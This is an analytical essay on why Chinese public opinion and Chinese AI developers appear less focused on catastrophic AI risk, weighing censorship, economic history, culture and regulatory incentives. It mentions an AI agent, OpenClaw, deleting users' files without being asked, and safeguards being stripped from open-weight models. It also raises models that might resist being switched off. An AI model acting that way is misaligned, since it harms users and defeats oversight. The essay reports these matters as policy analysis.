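Censorship can hide alarm about AI, but its existence does not show how much alarm there is. Suppose ten in every hundred users write that they fear losing control of AI, and censors delete nine of the ten posts. A foreign reader would see one post, the same number as if only one user in a hundred were afraid and censors deleted nothing. Researchers have ways of estimating hidden opinion, but they cannot do so from the scarcity of visible posts alone.

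Even the Chinese government may not know what people in China think about AI risk. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Nathan Law, 2026) explains that platforms now use AI to find forbidden posts and that the software learns from examples. As users become more careful and switch to puns and coded phrases, the software has fewer examples to learn from. Human censors still have to judge the doubtful cases.

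Censorship can also have two effects that the phrase "control, not consent" does not distinguish. It can silence people who are already worried, and it can keep others from hearing the reasons to worry. In the second case their calm is real, even though the state helped to produce it. Propaganda can also produce sincere attitudes. Bob Chen, an investor who used to do economic research at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told ChinaTalk that the government has persuaded people to see AI as a source of national pride, especially since DeepSeek's success. If the controls disappeared, silenced people could speak up at once, but people who sincerely admire DeepSeek might take years to change their minds, or might never do so.

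Optimism about AI can also exist without controls like China's. Nigeria has competitive elections, independent newspapers and unions that call national strikes, yet Nigerian respondents were even more positive about AI than Chinese ones. Something other than a lack of public criticism must explain their optimism, and it may explain part of China's.

The political explanation is weakest on AI catastrophe, because people in China discuss it openly. In February 2026 the state newspaper China Daily published *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which Zeng Yi told a commentator from People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could have catastrophic consequences. He said it was better to slow down a little than to risk something irreversible. The interview might have been meant for foreign readers, since China Daily is in English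 and has many of them. But that May, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research published a warning in Chinese, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which describes a statement that Andrew Yao and other scientists signed in London. They warned that within a year, groups with little technical skill might be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage today. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) reports that popular WeChat accounts also summarise Western essays on AI risk.

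A defender of the political explanation can answer that these warnings are safe to make. Zeng asks for an international institution and praises China's proposals for governing AI, but he does not name a Chinese company that should stop its work. The treatment of Lao suggests that anyone organising a petition to close DeepSeek's laboratory would be taking a risk. So the political explanation may account for the lack of a campaign against Chinese AI companies, but it does not account for a lack of fear about extinction among people who are free to read Zeng's warnings.

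### "Oriental despotism"

The political explanation can also become a stereotype. European writers have long imagined Asians as silent subjects of all-powerful rulers. Montesquieu, in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), defined despotism as government through fear and classed China as despotic. Karl Wittfogel revived the idea in *Oriental Despotism* (1957), arguing that the need to manage huge irrigation works had given rulers in China and elsewhere total power. He saw a similar despotism in the communist states of his own day.

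Daniel Vukovich, whose term "Sinological Orientalism" Mahoney borrowed, criticised more recent writing of this kind in *China and Orientalism* (2012). He argued that Western scholars and journalists judge China by what it lacks, such as a civil society. He also objected to accounts of the Mao years that present people as brainwashed or terrorised, because they leave out those who believed in what they were doing. Writers who say that Chinese people like AI only because the Party told them to also make this mistake.

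Yaqiu Wang mostly avoids it. She measures China against the United States, and much of her article lists things that China lacks. But Lao and the labour activists are Chinese people who wanted some of those things, so the standard is not just a foreign one. She also says that founders learned their caution from experience, which means they could unlearn it. Other writers are less careful. The Index on Censorship article gives a political explanation of why censors punish gloom, but it also appeals needlessly to national character, saying in passing that "the Chinese mindset was already deeply competitive and cynical".

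People in China have spoken out about jobs when the risk of speaking fell, which is evidence against the idea that they are quiet because they are obedient by nature. Taxi drivers protested against self-driving cars, and well-known voice actors objected in March 2026 when companies copied their voices without permission. According to Jiang, more workers are ready to sue now that a court has shown they can win.

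## The economic explanation: growth, layoffs and the job market

According to the economic explanation, people's experience of growth, layoffs and competition for jobs in China explains their views of AI in general, not only their complaints about work. Some writers who favour this explanation say people like AI because new technology has improved their lives for forty years. Others say people embrace it because they fear what happens to those who fall behind.

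### Forty years of gains

China's output per person grew nearly fiftyfold between the late 1970s and the early 2020s, according to Bequelin's essay in The Ideas Letter. Technology was a visible part of that growth. Zilan Qian, whose May 2026 essay in Asterisk is mainly about fear, points out that China had no high-speed railway in 2003 and 50,000 kilometres of it by 2025. People who had never had a bank card went straight from cash to paying by phone. Someone who has lived through such changes may assume, without much thought, that the next invention will be good too.

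The technology analyst Selina Xu makes a similar case in *The People's Republic of Techno-Optimists*, published in The Ideas Letter. She met successful middle-aged entrepreneurs who remembered eating meat once a year and earning ten dollars a month as university graduates. She thinks memories of poverty matter more to the average Chinese person than the loss of human agency that worries Americans. She writes that AI feels normal to people who once used ration coupons and now use payment apps.

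If growth explains the optimism, people who gained most should be the most optimistic, and optimism should weaken when the gains slow down. There are signs of this. ChinaTalk reports that young people, who will find it hard to live better than their parents, doubt many promises about the future, including those about AI. A July 2026 column in Semafor describes AI as the first technology in living memory that people in China have met with apprehension. But AI also threatens office jobs, which railways did not, so the slowdown may not explain the change in attitudes. Nigeria is harder to explain this way, because its respondents are even more positive than China's although its economy has grown far less.

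Memories of hardship can also make people cautious. The entrepreneurs Selina Xu met most feared that AI would return China to poverty and chaos, which they thought could happen if the country adopted it either too fast or too slowly.

### Layoffs and the "last bus"

Qian argues that foreigners mistake fear for enthusiasm, and she traces the fear to the 1990s. After China committed to a market economy in 1992, state factories designed for central planning had to compete, and many lost money. In 1997 the government decided to keep the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. Its slogan was "reduce headcount, increase efficiency". By the end of 1999 more than 24 million workers had lost state-sector jobs.

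The northeast suffered most. In Shenyang's Tiexi district, half of the 300,000 industrial workers lost their jobs. They also lost much of the support that a state employer, or *danwei*, had provided, which included housing, medical care, pensions and childcare. The government offered living allowances, retraining and tax breaks, but the money was often too little or never arrived.

Meanwhile the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold in ten years. Qian thinks this contrast led people to blame individuals. When some grew rich as others lost everything, personal effort was the easiest explanation, and the state encouraged this view by talking about self-improvement. People came to see economic change as a force of nature that they could only try to keep ahead of.

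She takes her name for this attitude from the anthropologist Xiang Biao, who directs a Max Planck Institute in Germany. China Books Review (2026) credits him with popularising several terms now used to discuss life in China, such as "involution", meaning competition that intensifies without getting anyone ahead. He came across the "last bus" during fieldwork in the northeastern province of Liaoning in the mid-2000s. His *The would-be migrant* (2014) describes people who paid about $8,000 for a contract to work in Japan, Singapore or South Korea for two or three years. Most had insecure jobs in China. They had watched well-connected people become millionaires from the sale of state assets, and they felt that anyone who missed this bus would miss everything.

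One of them, Liu Lan, had lost her job at a state factory and was cleaning a hotel part-time. She planned to work as a maid in Italy to pay for her daughter's education, and she told Xiang to think of the three years "as if I were in jail". Someone who counted applications for work abroad would have concluded that she was enthusiastic about Italy. Qian thinks foreigners make the same mistake when they infer enthusiasm for AI from the number of people in China who use it.

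Qian then follows the attitude through later "buses". Around 2001 the bus was English, which became a primary school subject, and crowds gathered in stadiums to shout phrases in it. In the late 2010s it was computer programming. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic AI courses because they were terrified of becoming obsolete. In 2026 thousands of people, including retirees and housewives, queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent that can organise email and book travel.

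Poe Zhao, an analyst in Beijing, interpreted the OpenClaw queues in the same way, telling Semafor that what looked like eager adoption was "closer to grassroots career panic". Qian accepts that some of the enthusiasm is genuine, particularly among people who did well out of the 1990s, and that one person can feel both enthusiasm and fear. She thinks most survey questions cannot separate the two. In *You've Got to Rely on Yourself . . . and the State!*, Xiang describes a similar mixture in politics. He observes that polls find high public acceptance of the government even though laid-off workers and landless peasants are plainly angry, and adds that they are also hopeful.

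### From emigration to AI agents

Qian connects two very different groups, villagers who wanted to work in Singapore and pensioners who want an AI agent, mostly through examples. She does not compare families or regions. If the layoffs caused the rush to AI, the children of laid-off workers in Shenyang should be more anxious to learn it than the children of people who prospered in Guangzhou, but nobody seems to have checked whether they are.

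She also applies one of Xiang's findings too broadly. To show that people blamed workers for their own misfortune, she quotes villagers who asked why others had gone overseas successfully "but you can't". In Xiang's paper, they were mocking people who had paid to go abroad and failed, often because a recruiter had cheated them. The same villagers sympathised with anyone who fell ill or lost a harvest, and with young people who failed to get into university. Xiang's explanation is that people could still see how effort led to success in education, whereas emigration seemed to depend on luck. We do not know whether the villagers would treat someone who failed to master AI like the failed student or like the failed emigrant.

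Much of this behaviour also occurs outside China. Qian says that Americans also take AI classes and try every new product, and that people there dismiss it as hype. Jensen Huang, head of the American chip company Nvidia, was the source of a warning that spread on WeChat that you will lose your job to someone who uses AI. People who never lived through a factory closure in Shenyang could also find that warning frightening.

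Fear does not always make people act, either. Jones-Jang's commentary *AI fear of missing out (AI FOMO)*, which is not about China, argues that many people intensely fear falling behind on AI and still do nothing. They think AI is indispensable but feel unable to master it.

Xiang's research suggests that people in China might act on their fear because they have the means to do so. About 80 percent of his would-be emigrants could pay from their own or their immediate family's savings. The reforms had taken away job security, but they had also let many city families buy their state-owned homes cheaply, and borrowing was fairly easy. In his account, competition was fierce because everyone had some resources and some hope. OpenClaw was similarly accessible, since programmers went door to door installing it for a fee and a retiree could start using it without learning anything difficult. The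 "last bus" account therefore works better if it includes the means to act as well as the fear.

### Who stands to lose

ChinaTalk looks at today's economy rather than that of the 1990s. Its reporters estimate that about 72 percent of Chinese workers have jobs that require physical presence, such as farming, building, cooking and delivering parcels, compared with 47 percent in the United States. Since current AI mainly threatens desk work, a smaller share of Chinese workers than American workers has an immediate reason to fear it.

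The reporters call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. For China, they added farm workers to a research centre's count of blue-collar workers. For the United States, they added up official occupational categories and included shop staff. Different methods could easily move either figure by several points, though probably not enough to close the 25-point gap.

It is less certain that physical work makes people feel safe. Job loss was the top worry, or tied for it, among Gillespie and colleagues' Chinese respondents. China installed more factory robots last year than the rest of the world combined, according to Semafor. Taxi driving is physical work, yet drivers in Wuhan worried enough about robotaxis to paralyse the service by repeatedly hailing and cancelling rides.

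Young people who want office careers have more to lose. Chinese households spend 17.1 percent of their income on education, the highest share in the world, hoping their children will get skilled jobs. In September 2025 the Tencent Research Institute surveyed more than 3,000 internet users and found that the younger they were, the more anxious they felt about their occupations. Nearly 80 percent worried that AI would devalue their skills. A Chinese developer joked about the same fear with a program called colleague.skill, which promises to "distill" a co-worker so that the work continues after AI replaces him.

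State employees are safer from layoffs, but they use AI too. Some experts estimate that around 50 million people are on a government-funded payroll, many with almost complete job security. A former organiser for the Communist Youth League told ChinaTalk that by the end of 2025 the organisation was using DeepSeek to write more than 80 percent of its speeches and reports. Fear of unemployment is a poor explanation for this, and people who have to restate the same approved phrases every week have an obvious reason to use AI for it.

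Data centres in China go uncontested partly because property rights are weak, which ChinaTalk traces to the way the country divides land ownership. The state owns urban land, and residents only have the right to use it for a limited time. The village owns rural land, and its head can often make a deal without the villagers' real consent. Environmental review is also weaker than in the United States. Many new city-dwellers have seen ugly or polluting factories go up near their homes, so a dull data centre may not bother them.

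The lack of local campaigns in China may also affect opinion indirectly. An American who joins a campaign over water or electricity bills meets other critics of AI and may start to worry about larger dangers.

### Promises in Shenzhen and Guiyang

In *This is China's Sputnik moment* (2023), Bingchun Meng, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, studied how people in China talk about AI and what they gain from it. She drew on policy documents, news reports and fieldwork in Shenzhen, a coastal metropolis, and Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou. Meng argues that the logic of international capital and the logic of a state devoted to development converge in how people talk about AI. She finds that in practice the politics of AI varies with government policy, the economics of the technology and the actions of the people involved.

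Commercial and official messages in China can sound alike, and a worker who hears both will conclude that she had better keep up. Two sentences that circulated there show the similarity, though they are not Meng's examples. Huang warned about losing your job to someone who uses AI, a message that also helps sell chips. A leading state newspaper wrote in 2019 that "when the era discards you, it will not even say goodbye".

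The rewards are spread much less evenly than the message. According to a seminar summary published by the University of Edinburgh, Meng's comparison of the two cities highlights inequality between regions and in how able different social groups are to imagine and shape the digital future. Her *Post-socialist imaginaries of the Digital Third Front* (2025) examines Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, the state-owned company that won the deal for Apple's first data centre in China. Officials have promoted Guizhou, which lags behind much of the country economically, as a centre for cloud computing. Meng studies their development policies and the fantasies and desires that people attach to big data.

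The title refers to an earlier attempt to develop the province. Sixth Tone reports that in the 1960s, when China feared war with the Soviet Union and the United States, Guizhou became a centre of Mao's "Third Front", a plan to move vital industries inland. Today, according to the student ChinaTalk interviewed, temporary workers build the data centres, outsiders get the technical jobs and young locals still leave. When she asked residents what the industry had done for them, they most often mentioned an annual Big Data Expo, when schools close and families look at the exhibits. A taxi driver said mildly that it was good for children to learn about technology.

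His answer would count as a favourable opinion of AI in many surveys. He has had little from the industry beyond a pleasant day out, and we can learn nothing from his answer about Daoism or fear of losing a job.

### Useful at work, silent on extinction

The economic explanation accounts well for attitudes to jobs and products, but its "last bus" version explains almost nothing about attitudes to AI catastrophe. A woman who believes that AI may kill everyone by 2040 still has a good reason to take an AI course now, because refusing would not stop the technology and might leave her without a job. Her attendance is therefore not evidence of what she thinks about extinction.

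OpenClaw is a small example of the difference. People installed it on their own phones and laptops despite repeated government warnings about its security risks. Semafor reports that the craze faded after users found that the agent could cause havoc, for instance by deleting files without being asked. People seem to have worried more about work than about an abstract warning, but to have changed their minds quickly after bad experiences. Deleted files are a trivial loss of control, however, and people may not get the chance to learn from experience in a catastrophe.

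The growth explanation is more useful for explaining attitudes to extinction risk. If every machine so far has stayed under human control, people may think of AI as another railway or telephone and find talk of extinction far-fetched. But Americans have also lived with useful inventions for generations, and they are more worried. Selina Xu suggests a simpler explanation, which is that artificial general intelligence does not feel imminent to most people in China. The country seems to her about a year behind the United States in both technology and hype. That could keep fear low whatever people's experience of growth.

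Xiang's later work offers another possible link between the job market and calm about catastrophe. In *Suspension*, Xiang (2021) compares Chinese workers to hummingbirds, which beat their wings frantically to stay in one place. The workers chase whatever opportunity is available now and dream of a good life much later, but lose sight of the five or ten years in between. A taxi driver in Guangzhou who worked twenty hours a day told him that health was something to worry about in the future. Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect it within about five or ten years, and workers too busy to think about their own health over that period are unlikely to think about superintelligence.

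This extends Xiang's idea well beyond his evidence, since he was writing about migrant workers, not AI. It would also apply to exhausted workers in other countries. But it explains a lack of alarm without assuming that people have considered the danger and accepted it.

### Recent experience or national character

The "last bus" mentality could itself be cultural. A habit of mind that many people share and pass on to their children is cultural in the everyday sense, and it would also fit Swidler's idea of culture as a tool kit. Qian sometimes describes the mentality as if it were a national trait, writing that history has taught "the Chinese" that they can cope only by changing themselves, and Selina Xu writes of "the Chinese psyche".

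A lesson from recent experience differs from a timeless national character because we can say when it began, who learned it and what might end it. In 1995 nearly 90 percent of employees in Liaoning worked for state-owned or collective enterprises, according to Xiang, and the region had no tradition of moving away for work. The hurry he found there ten years later was new. People with the same Confucian and Daoist heritage had lived in the same towns without this hurry, so the heritage cannot have produced it.

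Even the slogans are recent. Chinese schoolchildren learn that "those who fall behind get beaten." Qian traces this saying to a 1931 remark by Stalin, which Mao adapted in 1956, though it can sound like ancient wisdom about the rise and fall of dynasties.

An experience from a specific period can still become a stereotype if writers attribute it to everyone. Many young people in China talk of "lying flat", which means doing the minimum and refusing to compete. They look like an exception to the "last bus" account, but Qian says they are under so much pressure that they do not actually give up. If people who compete and people who refuse to compete both count as evidence for the account, it is hard to see what would count against it. Xiang's original claim is safer because it concerns particular people in a particular province.

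Someone born in 2004 cannot remember the layoffs of the 1990s. She may have learned from her parents that nobody will help her if she falls behind, or she may have noticed that youth unemployment is close to 17 percent. Fear that comes from today's job market should fade within a few years once graduates can find good work, while fear that comes from the 1990s should last longer and be strongest in families that lost their jobs then. If the fear came from an inherited national character, there would be no reason to expect a difference between those families and their neighbours.

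## The institutional explanation: what Chinese regulators and AI companies are rewarded for

The institutional explanation is about what companies and regulators do, which may have little to do with how anyone in China feels about AI. On this view, officials work on the problems their superiors judge them by, companies work on whatever lets them launch products and earn money, and neither has had much reason to work on AI catastrophe. It tries to account for the frontier-safety gap, meaning the difference between leading Chinese and Western AI developers in published work and commitments on catastrophic risk. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones of the moment.)

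### Measuring the gap

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and that nine of those had results available by launch day. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

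The companies may have run tests they kept private. The percentage also depends on how they release models. A company that issues a system in eight sizes and tests only the largest will have results for one release in eight, even if the other seven are too weak to be dangerous. Measuring a gap would also require a Western percentage counted the same way.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares companies across countries. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asked seven experts, including Zeng Yi, to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and the overall score averages six areas, three of which appear here.

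| Company | Based in | Overall score | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | D- | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | C- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | C- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | 0.65 | F | D | F |
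| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | D- | F | F |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The area most closely related to AI catastrophe is "existential safety", which covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The graders relied mainly on public documents, and the institute acknowledges that this made it hard to tell whether a company was doing little or just disclosing little. Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as whether a company reports to a process run by the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. To reduce such bias, the institute gave the graders a summary of Chinese regulation.

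Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation founded by Brian Tse, counts Chinese papers on frontier AI safety. Its *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) reported nearly 15 a month. The figure was about 36 by June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). The count has grown fast, but most of the research groups are at universities, so it is weak evidence about companies. It also doesn't measure the papers' quality or whether any developer uses them.

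In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, also signed safety commitments that closely mirror those developers from around the world had made at a summit in Seoul. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that by late 2025 compliance with the Seoul commitments was patchy worldwide, and that none of their Chinese signatories had fulfilled them. DeepSeek did not join a second round of the Chinese commitments in July 2025. A year later, the Future of Life Institute still found no published safety framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek. In such a framework, a developer says which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

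### Control and growth

The Chinese government can force technology companies to do things, so why it has not forced them to do this needs explaining. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that China's AI policy swings between control and growth. Leaders loosen the rules to help companies catch up when they think China is behind in technology, and tighten them when they think it is strong.

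From 2017 to early 2020 the leadership believed China was behind in AI, so it funded the field generously and barely regulated it. China's share of the world's investment in AI start-ups jumped from 11 percent to 48 percent in one year. Then Chinese companies came to dominate facial recognition, the economy rebounded from the first Covid lockdown, and leaders felt able to crack down. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped its affiliate Ant from selling shares to the public. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

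The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 reversed this. Chinese companies looked behind again, economic growth that year was only 3.1 percent, and youth unemployment reached 21.3 percent the following June. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules that would have required AI companies to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and everything their models produced, which no company could have done. Scholars published objections, Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July was softer.

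DeepSeek's success in early 2025 restored the leadership's confidence in Chinese technology, but the economy stayed weak. Venture capital investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in a year. Renewed confidence gave the leadership a reason to favour control, but the weak economy was a reason to favour growth instead, so Singer and Sheehan did not predict which it would choose.

Policy changed direction three times in eight years while the Confucian classics stayed the same, so the classics cannot explain the changes. But Singer and Sheehan fitted their pattern to the four periods after the fact, and it matches some better than others. Economic growth was healthy in the first period, at about 6.5 percent, yet the government left companies alone. This suggests that leaders' view of Chinese technology mattered more than the state of the economy.

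The pattern also explains how strictly the state regulated companies better than it explains which risks the state regulated. In the strictest years, officials worried about news feeds and fake videos, not about machines escaping human control. Senior scholars close to the government began to argue that catastrophic risk deserved attention only after 2022, when regulation was looser. If the leadership tightens control again, companies may simply get more rules about content.

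### What the regulator tests

Companies have to file their public chatbots with the Cyberspace Administration. They filed 64 AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Singer and Sheehan report that special teams from the regulator audited companies, focusing strongly on whether their models answered politically sensitive questions appropriately.

Suppose a company has ten safety engineers and wants to launch a chatbot in June. The launch may slip to August if the model says the wrong thing about Tiananmen, but it will go ahead on time even if nobody has checked whether the model could help someone make a virus or would resist being switched off. Even if the head of the team worries about superintelligence, she will still assign most of her engineers to preventing wrong answers about Tiananmen.

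*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) draws on meetings with Chinese developers at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. It reports that the leading laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and that loss of control over AI was largely absent from their priorities. Contacts close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. These are impressions from conversations, without figures for how companies divide their safety staff, so the effect on staffing remains an inference.

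The grades in the Index fit the inference. Z.ai and Alibaba did better than Meta and xAI on current harms, which includes performance on safety benchmarks, privacy and the marking of AI-generated content, but they got an F on existential safety. Chinese companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, but no comparable rule requires them to publish a plan for controlling superhuman AI. The graders thought Z.ai's and Alibaba's marks largely reflected Chinese regulation, not leadership on safety, and called leaving everything to government guidance "complete passivity".

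The government's first national standards on AI security had the same emphasis. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* notes that they dealt with current harms and not with emerging frontier risks. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Many Western officials would agree with that judgement about probability.

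A defender of the cultural explanation could reply that culture shapes the regulators too, and that perhaps they care so much about stability because Confucians value harmony. But a ruling party has its own reasons for wanting stability. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, published by the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin, even suggests that the official phrase "human-machine harmony" may be meant to prepare people for more monitoring by AI.

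If the institutional explanation is right, companies should begin to work on catastrophic risks once regulators begin to test for them. Some of this may be happening. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that in 2026 a major state-backed testing institution added frontier risks to its safety benchmark and China's main AI standards body set up a working group on AI safety. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory leads a new group on safety standards, according to ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*.

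Companies also took steps on safety. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that the developer Moonshot had limited the use of its Kimi model for cyberattacks. Thorbecke (2026) writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that safety is becoming harder for the Chinese industry to treat as a sideshow. The timing suggests that regulators may have prompted these changes, but alarming incidents involving foreign models in the same months could have prompted them without any pressure from regulators.

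### Many officials, different rewards

Many bodies with different goals shape China's AI policy. MERICS made this point in 2021, listing central and local governments, companies, academics and the public. It found that they had produced many ethical principles but few procedures. Baidu, Tencent and the facial-recognition company Megvii had all issued codes of ethics, but few companies had turned such codes into concrete steps. Megvii did create an ethics committee, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined.

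The MERICS researchers thought the gap between principles and practice was especially wide in China, though not unique to it. The government supports AI companies and is often a major customer, so a company could promise ethical AI and then sell ethnic-profiling tools to the police. They also found that public anger can change what companies do. When Robin Li, the head of Baidu, said in 2018 that Chinese people were less sensitive about privacy, users objected fiercely, and consumer complaints helped to bring about stricter rules on personal data. Li's remark was a cultural explanation that suited a company that collects data. Chinese companies have not faced similar public pressure to publish tests for catastrophic risks.

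Government agencies also compete with one another. Singer and Sheehan explain that officials watch the order in which agencies sign a regulation, because it affects budgets and promotions. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, signed the 2023 rules on generative AI first. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy and tends to favour growth, signed second, ahead of five other bodies. The industry ministry has a think tank, CAICT, which runs its own safety tests. CAICT invited companies to register for them, as Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, describes in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A company that fails to impress CAICT does not face the same consequences as one that fails the Cyberspace Administration's audit.

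According to Graylin and colleagues, local leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. A mayor who attracts an AI company can claim credit on at least three of these, but gets none for persuading the company to spend six months testing for loss of control. Another city may also lure the company away by offering it free offices.

The people best able to test a powerful model often lack the authority to obtain it. Paul Triolo, one of Graylin's co-authors, sees little evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can require Alibaba or DeepSeek to hand over a model before release, and the laboratory builds competing models itself. Similarly, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* points out that no single American institution clearly has responsibility for evaluating models or deciding on their release.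 Divided authority is therefore a poor explanation for a difference between the two countries, although it helps explain why official statements about catastrophe can take years to reach a company.

### Chips, prices and open models

Chinese developers often blame a shortage of computing power. Several told Graylin that if the United States really cared about safety, it would sell them more chips, because laboratories with few resources cut corners. This is plausible, since testing for dangerous abilities uses the same chips as training models and serving customers. Practitioners described Huawei's chips as about two generations behind the leading ones, and the most advanced Chinese models still depended largely on Nvidia hardware that developers accessed through partners abroad. The US government restricted this remote access too in November 2026, but that is too recent to have had a visible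 effect on safety work.

People who want more chips have an obvious reason to blame a chip shortage. Writing a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy also takes no chips, and Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek have published neither. xAI runs some of the largest AI data centres in the world and still got an F. By May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved purchases of Nvidia's H200 chips by about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Fudan University. These approvals may provide a better test of the argument. If scarcity is the main cause, these companies should start to publish more safety tests than Chinese rivals without approval.

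Competition on price could have a similar effect, because a company with thin margins will cut whatever its customers do not pay for. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese developers earn little at home from text and general assistants, though people do pay for video generation. The exhibition in Shanghai featured more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer a year later. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls the long-term prospects of the companies' business strategies uncertain. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, so it is probably under less pressure to make money than Z.ai. Yet DeepSeek scored lowest of the three Chinese companies in the Index, and Z.ai scored highest.

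A third possibility is that Chinese companies care more about useful products than about building a superhuman mind. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open development and rapid deployment across the economy. It leaves open whether China prefers this strategy or adopted it because chips were scarce. Developers in Shanghai defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. An engineer adapting a model for hotel bookings will check that it does not invent room prices, and may never ask whether it could seize power. But this explanation also fits DeepSeek badly, because the Future of Life Institute kept DeepSeek in its Index for the company's sustained investment in research aimed at superintelligence.

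Many Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that developers cannot recall these models and that users can remove their safeguards with further training. Once people run a model on their own computers, its developer cannot do much of what Western companies promise in their safety frameworks, such as watching for misuse and cutting off dangerous users. The developer can therefore promise less but has more reason to test before release, and testing has not kept up. An evaluation described in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in ability but far behind them in safety.

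Graylin thinks developers release open models more for commercial than political reasons. Laboratory leaders told him the government had not pressed them to close their models. Open release also benefits the government. Graham Webster writes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that it has put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may win China some goodwill. He infers that officials did not see models such as GLM-5.2 as an unacceptable risk, since they let companies publish them. But openness cannot be the whole explanation, because Alibaba has no published framework for the models it has kept closed either.

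Finally, a company behind the frontier can watch what happens to the leaders. If an American model has been in public use for four months without disaster, a Chinese developer may reasonably think that a model with similar abilities needs less testing. Eric Xu of Huawei and the economist Martin Chorzempa suggested something close to this about Chinese caution. The justification weakens as the gap narrows. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June 2026 GLM-5.2 could match Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at some tasks that require a model to act on its own, and that experts disagreed mainly about how quickly China was catching up. A follower also cannot rely on the leaders' experience if it releases its model openly and they did not, because users can misuse an open model in ways the leaders' safeguards prevented.

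### Western companies under similar pressure

If Chinese culture caused the gap, Western companies should do clearly better as a group. On the Index, the three Chinese companies average 0.74, and Meta, xAI and Mistral average 0.77, which is practically the same. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind average 2.32. Most of the gap is therefore between those three companies and everyone else.

The cultural explanation does not easily account for Mistral and xAI. Mistral came last and xAI scored below Alibaba, even though Mistral's founders grew up with the European Enlightenment tradition and xAI's engineers presumably know films such as *The Terminator*. Both companies compete with richer or more advanced rivals, and Mistral, like DeepSeek, releases open models. Similar pressures seem to lead companies in Paris and Hangzhou to stay silent about AI risk.

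A defender can fairly ask why the three top-ranked companies are all Western and no Chinese company has joined them. Being Western does not explain their rank, because the company in last place is Western too. The three leaders have the strongest models, a great deal of money and many critics. They also have legal reasons to publish. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Law is not enough by itself, since Mistral is in Europe and has no full framework. Commitments can also weaken under competition anywhere. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous, and some of them cited what competitors might do.

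Chinese companies also differ from one another. Z.ai answered the institute's questionnaire, while Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Alibaba disclosed more than its Chinese peers about how its models might act against their makers' intentions. The graders found no progress worth highlighting at DeepSeek. But the differences are small. All three companies scored below 1, while the American ones ranged from 0.65 to 2.66. Such a narrow range suggests that something the Chinese companies share, which could be their culture but could also be their regulator, keeps their scores low.

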